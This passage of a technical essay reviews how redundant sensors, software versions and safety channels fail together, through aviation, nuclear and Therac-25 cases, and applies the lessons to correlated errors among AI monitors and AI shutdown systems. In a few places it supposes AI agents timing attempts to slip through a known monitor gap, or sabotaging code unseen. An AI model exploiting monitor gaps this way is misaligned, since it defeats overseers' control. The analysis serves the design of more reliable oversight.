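- In normal operation, the computers limited how fast the value could change.

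At the end of the 1.2-second hold, the computers took one new average of sensors 1 and 2 without comparing it with the median or limiting its change. They would therefore accept a second false reading that arrived at exactly that moment.

Airbus ran simulations to find which readings would reproduce the aircraft's recorded movement. The table shows the sequence of readings that matched the first pitch-down.

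| Moment | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Value used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first spike | About 2.3° | About 2.3° | 2.3° |
| First spike begins | False high value | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| 1.2 seconds later, during a second spike | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° |
| After the second spike | About 2.3° | 2.3° | Falls gradually from 26° |

At 26°, two protective functions acted together and moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 10°, which was close to the largest movement the functions could command. The captain's control inputs had no effect for about 1.8 seconds. The aircraft pitched down again less than three minutes later, though less sharply.

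The ATSB found that the faulty unit had sometimes labelled the value of one quantity as another, so the flight computers could receive an unrelated value as an angle of attack. The investigators never established the trigger. The unit's own range check missed the errors because it ran before the mislabelling, and most of the false values were within the permitted range anyway. Each spike in the data lasted less than a second, so the flight computers did not reject the unit either.

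The system recorded faults in all three of its primary flight computers, although they were healthy. Each computer has two halves that perform the same calculations and compare results. The halves sampled the false readings at slightly different moments, so their results differed. The pilots received messages about the flight computers, but no timely instruction to switch off the air data from the faulty unit.

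Different teams had written the software for the two halves, but from the same specification. Using separate teams protects against a coding mistake by one of them, but not against a gap in the algorithm that both have to implement.

Airbus had introduced the gap in the early 1990s while correcting another problem found in flight tests. Its safety assessment had recognised that a falsely high angle reading could push the nose down, but had not identified this cause. The redesigned software has no 1.2-second hold, and it rejects a unit whose readings oscillate. Before the new software was ready, Airbus told crews to switch off a unit that showed signs of the fault. When another Qantas A330 developed the same fault in December 2008, its crew switched off the air data after 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not pitch down.

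### A failed accelerometer returns

A system can also correctly exclude a faulty sensor, then start using it again. On 1 August 2005, Malaysia Airlines Flight 124, a Boeing 777, was climbing after take-off from Perth when its instruments indicated that it was flying both too fast and too slowly. The nose rose, and the aircraft climbed to about 41,000 feet while its airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The pilots regained control and returned to Perth.

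The 777's main data unit contains six accelerometers, which measure changes in motion. ATSB's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007) reconstructs how one of them came back into use:

1. In June 2001 accelerometer 5 failed and began to produce false high readings. The unit stopped using it.
2. Each time the aircraft's electrical system shut down and restarted, the unit restarted too. A maintenance computer still held a record of the failure, but the unit's software did not check that record at start-up.
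3. On 1 August 2005 accelerometer 6 failed. The software excluded it, but also began to use accelerometer 5 again in the values it sent to the flight controls.

The unit's navigation outputs, such as ground speed and position, stayed correct throughout. It therefore still had valid acceleration data when it sent false values to the flight controls and marked them as valid.

The error had been present in every version of the software. In one early version, other functions happened to suppress its effect. A revision in December 1998 changed those functions to make the unit easier to repair, which exposed the error. Certification tests of the 777's unit had never combined a high false reading, a restart and a second failure. In the Therac-25 radiation machine, removing a hardware safeguard similarly exposed an old software error.

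Redundancy also gave the airline little reason to replace the unit. Boeing had designed it to keep working after internal failures so that airlines could postpone repairs. It flew for four years with a failed accelerometer. One of its processors failed in November 2004 and a gyroscope in May 2005, but neither failure produced a new kind of message because the maintenance system already showed a general internal fault. Boeing told investigators that airlines based the decision to remove a unit in this condition on economics rather than safety. A 2007 conference paper by Johnson and Holloway treats the incident as a case of failure masking, in which a system tolerates faults so well that people do not notice it has lost redundancy.

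The ATSB concluded that one safeguard prevented a more severe upset. The flight computer compared the main unit's acceleration values with those from a separate backup unit and used mid-value selection to limit extreme ones. The backup had its own accelerometers and a different type of gyroscope. Boeing had kept this safeguard even though its analysis during development had indicated that the main unit could never produce such false values.

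US regulators first ordered airlines to reinstall the early version in which the error had no effect. The manufacturer then developed a corrected version and tested it by making several parts fail and restarting the unit. It also searched repair records and found four other units in which two accelerometers had failed. No false output had been reported from any of them, probably because most accelerometers output zero, rather than a high value, when they fail.

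### Ice in the speed probes

In the Air France 447 accident, the computers correctly rejected faulty airspeed data but had no reliable airspeed data left to use. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice crystals blocked its pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes that measure airspeed by sensing the pressure of the oncoming air. The airspeed on the captain's display fell from about 275 to 60 knots, and the standby display showed a similar drop moments later.

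According to BEA's *Accident on 1st June 2009 to the Airbus A330-203* (2012), the French investigators' presentation of their findings, the measured speeds temporarily disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls changed to a mode with fewer protections. The Flight Safety Foundation describes the rejection of the speed data as the system "reacting as designed". However, the A330's main protection against high angles of attack works only in the normal mode, as the ATSB explains in its report on the Qantas flight. Losing the speed data therefore also removed this protection against a stall.

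One of the pilots then pulled the nose up. The crew did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it, and recognised too late that the aircraft was leaving its flight path. It stalled and fell into the Atlantic within about four and a half minutes, killing everyone on board.

A reactor that loses its sensors can shut down, but an aircraft in cruise has no equivalent safe state, so its computers handed control to the pilots when the pilots had the least reliable information. For any fail-safe design, someone first has to establish that its fallback state is safe.

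The icing that blocked the probes was already a known problem. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that Airbus and Air France had begun to replace the probes because of it, but had not yet reached this aircraft. EASA had recognised how serious such events could be but had not required the replacement.

In August 2009 EASA required airlines to replace the type of probe used on Flight 447 and to install another manufacturer's probes in at least two of the three positions. Probes from both manufacturers still measure air pressure through a small opening and fly through the same cloud. Comparing the readings on Flight 447 revealed the problem only because the probes did not all give the same wrong speed at the same time.

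### A light that showed the command

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, an accurate indicator light misled the operators about whether a relief valve was closed. On 28 March 1979, pressure rose in one of the plant's reactors, and the valve opened to release steam and water. It then stuck open when the pressure fell. The President's Commission, which investigated the accident, found that the light in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent. The operators took this to mean that the valve was closed.

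Water escaped through the valve for about two hours and 22 minutes. BTW Media lists several signs of the leak: the drain pipe was hotter than normal, pressure in the reactor was falling, radiation in the containment building was rising, and water was collecting in the building's sump. But no instrument directly showed the valve's position or how much water remained in the reactor. The operators reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted.

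The plant had installed the light because the same valve had stuck open a year earlier, but the light monitored the electrical command rather than the valve. More lights on the same circuit would not have helped, because they would all have shown that the signal had gone out. A position switch on the valve or a flow meter in the drain pipe would have measured the result of the command. US rules introduced after the accident require control rooms to show directly whether relief and safety valves are open or closed.

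In a system that stops AI agents, a dashboard that marks a job as stopped as soon as the termination request goes out shows only that the request was sent, like the light at Three Mile Island. A record from the inference engine that the job has received no further output would be better evidence. Confirming that the job's own code had also stopped would require a separate check on the machines running it.

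### What case reports can show

These reports explain how particular failures happened, often down to a fraction of a second, but they are much less useful for estimating how often such failures happen. The six cases here each illustrate a different mechanism, so they can't be used to judge which mechanism is most common.

Unusually, the Qantas report gives a rate for this kind of accident. The ATSB counted one in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the closely related A340, or fewer than 3.6×10⁻⁸ per hour. It compared this with the certification guidance for hazardous failures, which allows at most 10⁻⁷ per hour. But with only one event, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 9×10⁻¹⁰ to 2×10⁻⁷ per hour, so the record alone can't show that the design met the limit.

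Minor faults are harder to count because they often aren't investigated. The unit that failed on Flight 72 had produced similar spikes on a flight in September 2006. The crew received false stall warnings for about half an hour, then switched the unit off. Technicians tested it, found nothing wrong and returned it to service. The ATSB considered this reasonable, since faults in a single redundant unit are common and usually don't affect the flight. It also found that manufacturers generally hear about such faults only when an airline removes the unit, and that airlines' records often don't identify which unit was involved.

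The number of times that voting or filtering worked is therefore mostly unknown. A search can sometimes recover part of it, as the one for other double accelerometer failures did. The BFU tried to use airlines' analyses of routine flight data to estimate how often angle-of-attack sensors freeze, but the analyses used different methods, and the bureau did not have full details of them. Operators of AI monitors could make such counts easier by recording every disagreement between monitors, including those that turned out not to matter.

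Even a reliable rate would apply only to faults that occur by chance. The gap in Airbus's filter rarely mattered because false readings seldom arrived at the intervals needed to pass through it. An AI agent that knew of a similar gap in its monitor could time every attempt to pass through that gap.

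## Software monitors and hardware circuits compared

The gap in the filter on Qantas Flight 72 was a design flaw, so all three primary flight computers had it, and a new one would have had it too. A thermometer that has drifted is easier to deal with because the one beside it is probably still right. The benefit of a second or third monitor therefore depends partly on whether the monitors are circuits or programs.

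### How circuits and programs fail

| | Hardware circuit | Software monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Usual causes | Wear, corrosion, heat, broken wires, random upsets | Mistakes in code, specification or settings; changes in the services it depends on |
| Timing | Gradual, or at an unpredictable moment | Whenever a particular input or internal state occurs |
| Typical wrong output | A stuck, drifted or missing signal | Anything, including a plausible wrong answer |
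| Identical copies | Often fail at different times | Contain the same mistake and fail on the same input |
| Loss of power | Can be wired to cause a stop | Causes a stop only if the receiving system treats silence as one |
| Repair | A new part restores the original condition | A restart may hide the fault, and a correction may add a new one |

A random upset is a brief disturbance, such as a particle of radiation that flips a stored bit.

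Circuit designers can design around the ways parts usually break. In the Babcock & Wilcox wiring, for example, loss of current causes a trip, a principle called de-energise to trip. A program with a design mistake, however, keeps running and gives wrong answers on time and in the right format. A watchdog timer or a fail-closed service does not catch this because it reacts only when the answers stop.

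Tests also reveal less about software than about hardware. A thermometer that reads correctly at 300°C and 340°C is almost certainly correct at 320°C, because its physical properties change smoothly. A program can be right at both temperatures and wrong at 320°C alone, or wrong only on every 256th run.

In a digital protection system, the redundant copies of a program receive nearly the same inputs at nearly the same time. Rolland and Schneider (2022) warn in *Lessons Learned in PRA Modeling of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* that one software error could therefore disable the whole system. They studied a digital unit that starts emergency generators at a US nuclear plant and found that its failure records did not always separate hardware faults from software faults. For example, if a technician replaces a card and restarts the system, the restart alone may have fixed the problem.

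Software also changes more often than wiring. About 36% of failures in digital control equipment originate during maintenance and updates after installation, according to *Modeling of Digital I&C and Software Common Cause Failures*, by Enzinna, Jockenhoevel-Barttfeld and colleagues.

One clear advantage of digital equipment is that it can test itself continuously. This immediately reveals many faults that would stay hidden in an older circuit until the next proof test.

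### Hardware design faults and silent chip errors

Hardware can have design faults too, and identical parts share them. In 1994, users of Intel's Pentium processor discovered that it gave slightly wrong answers to certain divisions. A table in the chip lacked five entries, so every copy of that design made the same errors.

Well-designed parts can also fail together in harsh conditions. Littlewood explains in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that if components are more likely to fail in some operating environments than in others, a redundant system is generally less reliable than the formulas for independent failures predict. The frozen sensors near Perpignan are an example, since the water and the cold reached more than one of them.

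Physical faults in chips can also affect the programs that run on them. Some processors pass their factory tests but occasionally calculate a wrong result without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. In 2021 Google engineers reported finding a few such cores per several thousand machines. Meta reported in 2024 that training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 graphics processors was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, and it attributed six of those interruptions to silent data corruption. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Amazon researchers compared faulty machines with healthy ones and found that the errors were usually small but could change a model's final weights or cause sudden jumps in its training error.

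Voting among identical copies of a program helps against this kind of fault if the copies run on different machines, because a bad chip then corrupts only one copy.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died of their injuries. The machine could treat a patient directly with a weak beam of electrons, or fire a beam about 100 times as strong at a metal target to produce X-rays. It could endanger a patient by firing the strong beam without the target in place.

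An earlier model, the Therac-20, had electrical and mechanical interlocks that blocked this combination whatever the computer did. AECL left some of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who published the standard investigation in 1993, traced the accidents they could explain to two programming errors.

In Texas, where two of the patients died, the operator had selected X-rays by mistake and corrected this to electrons within about eight seconds. The program was still setting the machine's magnets and missed part of the change, so the strong beam fired with no target in the way. In Washington State, the program checked the target's position only when a counter was not zero. The program added 1 to the counter on each pass, but the counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check.

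The dose monitor did not reveal the problem because the beam was so strong that it saturated the detectors. After one of the Texas overdoses, the display showed 6 units delivered out of the 202 requested.

The Therac-20 turned out to have the same timing error, but there it had only blown fuses, because the hardware interlocks stopped the beam. The machine's years of safe operation were therefore evidence that the interlocks worked, and AECL had no good reason to treat them as evidence that the software was safe.

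AECL excluded programming errors from its 1983 safety analysis, reasoning that tests had already reduced them and that software does not wear out. It considered only computer errors caused by faulty hardware or random upsets, and on this basis put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹. After the accidents, AECL added protective hardware, including a circuit that could shut off the beam independently of the computer.

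### Twenty-seven programs for one task

If identical copies of a program share every mistake, one remedy is N-version programming, in which different people write each version and the versions vote. Some designers used it in the 1980s. Two programs controlled the flaps of the Airbus A310 and disconnected the system if they disagreed, and a Swedish railway system turned its signals red if its two programs disagreed.

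Calculations of the benefit of multi-version programming often assumed that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two US universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor.

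Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out shared mistakes. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared each program's 241 outputs per case with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, and in two of those cases eight failed. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on a blog about software engineering data. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

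Four programmers made the same subtle mistake of comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does when precision is limited. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180°, as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson attributed these errors to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical methods, not to the specification. Programs from the two universities had faults in common, and the student with the most real-time programming experience made several of the same mistakes as others.

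Supporters of N-version programming objected that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of these faults, and that their own experiments had found few identical ones. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had never tested for independence. Counting identical faults does not test for it, because programs can fail on the same input for different reasons. A NASA-led experiment, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, used 20 programs from four universities and a development method close to the critics' own, and also found that failures were not independent.

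Voting still reduced failures. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, single programs failed in 0.07% of cases on average, while groups of three that voted failed in 0.004%, about 18 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed in about one case in a million. Because the programs shared mistakes, the groups failed nearly 40 times as often as that.

### Why separate authors make the same mistakes

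*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already given a mathematical reason to expect this result. Of all the programs that competent programmers might write for a task, let θ(x) be the share that fail on input x. A randomly chosen program then fails on a random input with probability E[θ], the average of θ over all inputs.

Two separately written programs both fail on input x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that they fail together is

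E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term, (E[θ])², is the probability that both programs fail if their failures are independent. Var(θ) cannot be negative, so the programs fail together at least that often. The two probabilities are equal only if θ is the same for every input that occurs in practice, meaning that all such inputs are equally hard.

Suppose that 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and that each of the remaining 1% causes 10% of programs to fail. A single program then fails on 0.1% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million. Instead, they fail together on 1% × 10% × 10% of inputs, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. This can happen even if the programmers did not copy from each other and were trained separately.

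Adding versions still reduces failures in this model, but more slowly than if versions failed independently. In one hypothetical case that Eckhardt and Lee calculated, a single program fails on two inputs in 10,000, and no input causes more than 10% of programs to fail. Bringing the probability of failure below one in a billion takes 17 voting versions when inputs vary in difficulty, compared with five if failures were independent.

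On an input that more than half of all programs get wrong, a majority vote is more likely to be wrong than a single program, as in von Neumann's formula, and adding versions makes an error more likely still. The same reasoning applies to AI models used as monitors if some kinds of misconduct are hard for every model to recognise.

### Forcing the programs to differ

Eckhardt and Lee treat all the programs as coming from one population. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), Littlewood and Miller instead consider teams that must use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing techniques. An input then has one difficulty, θ_A, for programs written by method A and another, θ_B, for programs written by method B. The probability that one program of each kind fails on the same input is

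E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, in which case the pair does better than independent programs would.

For example, suppose that 20% of method A programs fail on each of a certain 0.5% of inputs, and 20% of method B programs fail on each of a different 0.5%. On average, a program from either method fails on 0.1% of inputs, and two method A programs fail together on 0.02%. A method A program and a method B program never fail together.

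This is the best theoretical argument for diversity, and *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes the covariance as the deciding factor, but designers seldom know its value. They can require different languages or suppliers, but that does not guarantee that the programs will tend to fail on different inputs.

### The experiment repeated with AI programmers

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with programs written by AI. They used 23 models in five agent systems and had each model write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, so the experiment also tested whether differences in language and supplier reduce shared failures. The agents received the original specification, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the acceptance tests.

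On a million random cases, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. At least two programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Of the 210 possible pairs among the 21 programs that failed, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of these pairs used different languages or agent systems.

Most of the shared failures came from one geometry error. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form an obtuse triangle, a smaller circle can contain them.

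| Experiment | Programs | Average failure rate, single program | Average failure rate, three programs voting | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 0.07% | 0.004% | 18 times |
| NASA-led experiment | 20 | 0.6% | 0.02% | 30 times |
| Ron and colleagues | 48 | 0.039% | 0.013% | 3 times |

Ron and colleagues conclude that N-version programming with AI agents is useful in practice. Their average probably overstates the benefit, because one program caused more than half of all the failures and voting easily overrides a single bad program. Without that program, the average for single programs falls from 387 failures per million cases to about 173, not far above the 131 for groups of three.

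The published counts suggest that about 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 or so inputs, so a program picked at random has a 38% chance of being one of them. If three programs picked at random vote, there is a 31% chance that at least two are among the 18, so voting gave little protection against the most common mistake.

Using only programs from OpenAI's Codex would have helped more, since none of its 11 accepted programs failed. But all 48 programs had passed the acceptance tests, and the differences between them appeared only in the million further cases. The experiment also used a single specification and one program per combination of model and language, so different samples from the same models might give different counts.

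### Digital equipment in working reactors

Random test cases only roughly approximate real operation. *Review and Update of I&C Component Reliability* (Eide, 2016) covers US records from 1998 to 2015 for two kinds of Westinghouse equipment. The first, Eagle-21, is a digital system that processes sensor readings and compares them with setpoints. The second, the solid-state protection system, contains the electronic cards that count the channels' votes, including the driver cards that were the weak point in the earlier Westinghouse study.

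Twelve plants used Eagle-21 for a total of 216 reactor-years, and about 45 used solid-state logic for a total of 810. Eide counted failures much as the earlier study had, with each unclear case counted as a fraction of a failure. The table gives the results for the parts that failed during tests of the reactor trip function.

| Part | Failures in tests | Number of tests | Estimated probability of failure per test |
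|---|---|---|---|
| Eagle-21 main processor | 1 | 2,482 | 6.0×10⁻⁴ |
| Solid-state logic card | 4.5 | 103,680 | 4.8×10⁻⁵ |
| Solid-state driver card | 1 | 6,480 | 2.3×10⁻⁴ |

The Eagle-21 processor appears 12 times as likely to fail as a logic card, but this estimate is based on one failure, and the processor does far more work than a card.

Eide found no common-cause failure in the Eagle-21 equipment, though two events could have become one. At one plant, staff checked a water-level channel with the wrong calibration instrument and reset its correct setpoint to a wrong value. They checked the instrument only when the next channel also seemed to be out of calibration. Otherwise they could have put the same error into all three channels. In the other event, high humidity caused several false alarms. The solid-state equipment had one common-cause failure, when a mistake during a test disabled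 both trains of a protective function, which staff noticed immediately. None of these events involved a software error.

This record is reassuring but too short to show that shared software faults are very rare. With no events in 216 reactor-years, the true rate could still be as high as one event per 70 or so reactor-years, at 95% confidence. Most of those years also contained no accident, so a fault triggered only by accident conditions would have stayed hidden.

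AREVA's Teleperm XS protection system has a longer record. Enzinna and colleagues, who worked for the company, report 250 million hours of processor operation without a common-cause software failure. By the same statistics, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1.2×10⁻⁸ per hour. They argue that ordinary running time is relevant because the system executes the same instructions in every cycle, so an emergency puts no extra load on it.

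That argument is good for the operating system but weaker for the trip logic, whose inputs do change in an emergency. The company's analysts relied on expert judgment and an international standard for the trip logic. They assigned a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ per demand to a simple trip based on one measurement.

A longer record would not be enough for the most demanding uses. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming that software versions fail independently at the reliability life-critical systems need. At one failure per billion hours, a single machine would run for more than 100,000 years before its first failure was likely.

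### How regulators treat shared software faults

Neither tests nor records can rule out a shared software fault, so nuclear regulators often require designers to assume that one will happen. The usual protection is a diverse actuation system, a second system that can stop the reactor or start emergency cooling if the main protection system fails. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Criteria for Diverse Actuation Systems for Nuclear Power Plants* (2018) describes how countries design them.

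Some countries prefer a simple backup system with no computer. Others allow programmable equipment of a different design, or assign the backup functions to the plant's existing control systems. The backup may cover only the more frequent kinds of accident. According to the guide, countries have not agreed on how much diversity is enough.

Whether the backup needs its own sensors depends on which fault the designer is worried about. Both systems can use the same sensors if the backup is meant to guard against errors in the main system's software. If the designer is worried that the specification overlooked a type of accident, the backup may need a different way of detecting it.

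The IAEA also advises designers to keep the backup simple, with few functions, inputs and settings. This advice can conflict with self-testing, the main advantage of digital equipment, because self-tests require more code, which can also contain mistakes.

In the United States, a 1993 NRC policy requires designers of digital protection systems to consider each accident in the plant's safety analysis together with a shared software fault. If the fault would disable a necessary function, the plant needs a diverse way to perform that function or a suitable substitute function. The backup equipment may have a lower safety grade if its quality is sufficient. Operators also need displays and manual controls independent of the main system's computers.

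In May 2023 the NRC's commissioners expanded the policy. Applicants can now use a risk analysis to argue that a particular shared fault matters little, or that measures other than diversity are enough. Such an argument needs an estimate of how likely the fault is, but operating records support only a rough one.

### A channel simple enough to be perfect

Sizewell B, a nuclear plant in England, has two protection systems, and either can shut down the reactor. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults, so the system was required to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The other system is hard-wired and much simpler.

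Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, ask how reliable a two-channel system is. If both channels are complex, Littlewood and Miller's formula applies, so the system's reliability depends on an unknown covariance. Multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities would usually overestimate that reliability.

Littlewood and Rushby describe the simple channel differently. In place of how often channel B fails, they use the probability that it is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect. The argument then has four steps:

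1. The pair fails only if both channels fail on the same demand. If B is perfect, this cannot happen.
2. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails every time A does.
3. The probability that the pair fails is then no higher than the probability that A fails on this demand and B is imperfect.
4. Whether B is perfect does not change from one demand to the next. If A fails, the demand may be a hard one, but a perfect B handles hard demands too. A's failure therefore provides no evidence about whether B is perfect, and the probability that the pair fails is at most p_A × p_B.

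The last step does not work with two complex channels, because a failure of A suggests that the demand is hard, which makes B more likely to fail on it too.

The argument treats p_A and p_B as known, but in practice assessors have to estimate them, and their doubts about the two may be connected. If A fails a test because its developers misunderstood a requirement, for example, B's developers may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C that some common problem defeats both channels:

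C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, which matches a limit that UK nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common-cause failure. With p_A = 10⁻³ and p_B = 10⁻², the total is about 2×10⁻⁵, or one failure in 50,000 demands. If better engineering reduced both p_A and p_B to 10⁻⁴, their product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵ because shared causes set a lower limit, as in the beta-factor model.

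The value of p_B is the hardest to defend. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for a simple channel after extensive testing and formal verification (mathematical proof that a design meets its specification), but they admit that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities. If the final tests reveal a single fault, the claim of perfection fails and the developers must replace the whole channel. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to "quasi-perfect" channels in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

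The calculation also leaves out hardware failures and holds only if the channels share almost no equipment. Two perfect programs that read the same stuck thermometer would both miss the danger. As in any 1oo2 system, B adds its own false stops.

The logic that connects the channels must also be correct. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London because their feed tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one the system had selected as healthier could not send commands. A separate unit monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored the unit's low-fuel alarm unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers did this to avoid false alarms.

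In an AI shutdown system, a transcript reader could serve only as channel A, because nobody can specify its task precisely enough to prove it is perfect. A fixed limit on how much data an agent may send out is simple enough to be channel B. But the multiplication applies only to dangers that both channels can stop, and a data limit does not stop an agent that sabotages code without sending anything out.

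## Experiments on whether AI monitors fail together

A designer who wants several AI monitors can take them from different companies and hope that they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Stanford University's Helm leaderboard.

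Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. The researchers therefore took only the questions that both models got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer. Helm's questions have three wrong options each, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, models choosing at random would agree 12.7% of the time, while the average pair agreed 42.3% of the time.

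Models from the same developer agreed 6.6 percentage points more often on the Hugging Face questions and 2.2 points more often on Helm. On Helm, accuracy made a larger difference than having the same developer. The researchers' regression implies that two models of average accuracy from different companies choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, rising to 74% if each is one standard deviation more accurate. Choosing different suppliers therefore removes only a small part of the overlap, while choosing more accurate models increases it.

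Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. Each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after accounting for accuracy. An AI monitor may likewise overrate an agent that shares its weaknesses.

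If a monitor can report only "stop" or "continue", each case has only one wrong answer, so two monitors that are both wrong about a case always agree. The important measure for such monitors is how often they are wrong about the same case.

### The effective number of monitors

A monitor's error score is 1 on each case it gets wrong and 0 on the others. The correlation ρ between two monitors' error scores is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they err on exactly the same cases.

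Suppose n monitors have error scores with the same variance σ², and every pair has the same correlation ρ. The variance of their average adds up n variances and n(n − 1) covariances:

[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²]/n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n

The average of m independent monitors would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of monitors:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

All n monitors count in full when ρ is 0, but together they count as only one when ρ is 1. As n grows, m approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ, which has the same form as the 1/β limit in the beta-factor model.

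Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven developers. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their majority label counted as correct. Each model was wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs, and the mean correlation between their errors was 0.391:

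9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9/4.128 = 2.18

The nine judges therefore provided about as much information as two independent ones. Five of them were already equivalent to 1.96 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that figure above about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1%. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on about one item in 25,000, the product of their nine error rates. On 29 of the 51 items, all nine chose the same wrong label. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges.

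The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. In a simulation, independent judges with the same individual error patterns reached about 94%. Item difficulty explained only 7% of this gap, or 14% when measured on a finer scale. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, but asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Weighted votes and similar methods closed at most 11% of the gap, except for those that were too unstable to rely on.

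Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be worth four to six independent votes on the same kinds of task. That comparison favors people for two reasons. The simulation drew each person's label independently, and the human majority defined the right answer, so a mistake shared by most people could not be counted as one.

The evidence on model families is mixed. In Kohli's panel, judges from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44, against 0.39 for judges from different developers. The most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, found a larger difference, with correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Its 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still outperformed each of its members, so voting can help even when the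 effective number of votes is low.

### What a majority vote loses

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote scored 0.843, lower than the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.905. Yet on 98.4% of the questions (all but five), at least one model answered correctly.

The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority of 15 models that erred independently, with the same average accuracy of about 75%, would have been right about 98% of the time.

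The vote beat 11 of the 15 models, so it is a reasonable choice unless the operator knows which model is best. Using that model alone would then give better answers.

Some shared errors came from the questions rather than the models. Of the five questions that every model missed, one depended on a document the models had not received, one was ambiguous and one concerned a point that lawyers dispute.

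Unlike an exam, a shutdown system can act on any single alarm, though doing so causes more false stops.

### Accurate judges and shared mistakes

More accurate monitors make fewer errors but tend to share more of them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured this in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* with judges that picked the better of two responses. The table shows results on the same 400 pairs.

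| Panel | Average accuracy | Mean correlation | Effective number | Majority-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
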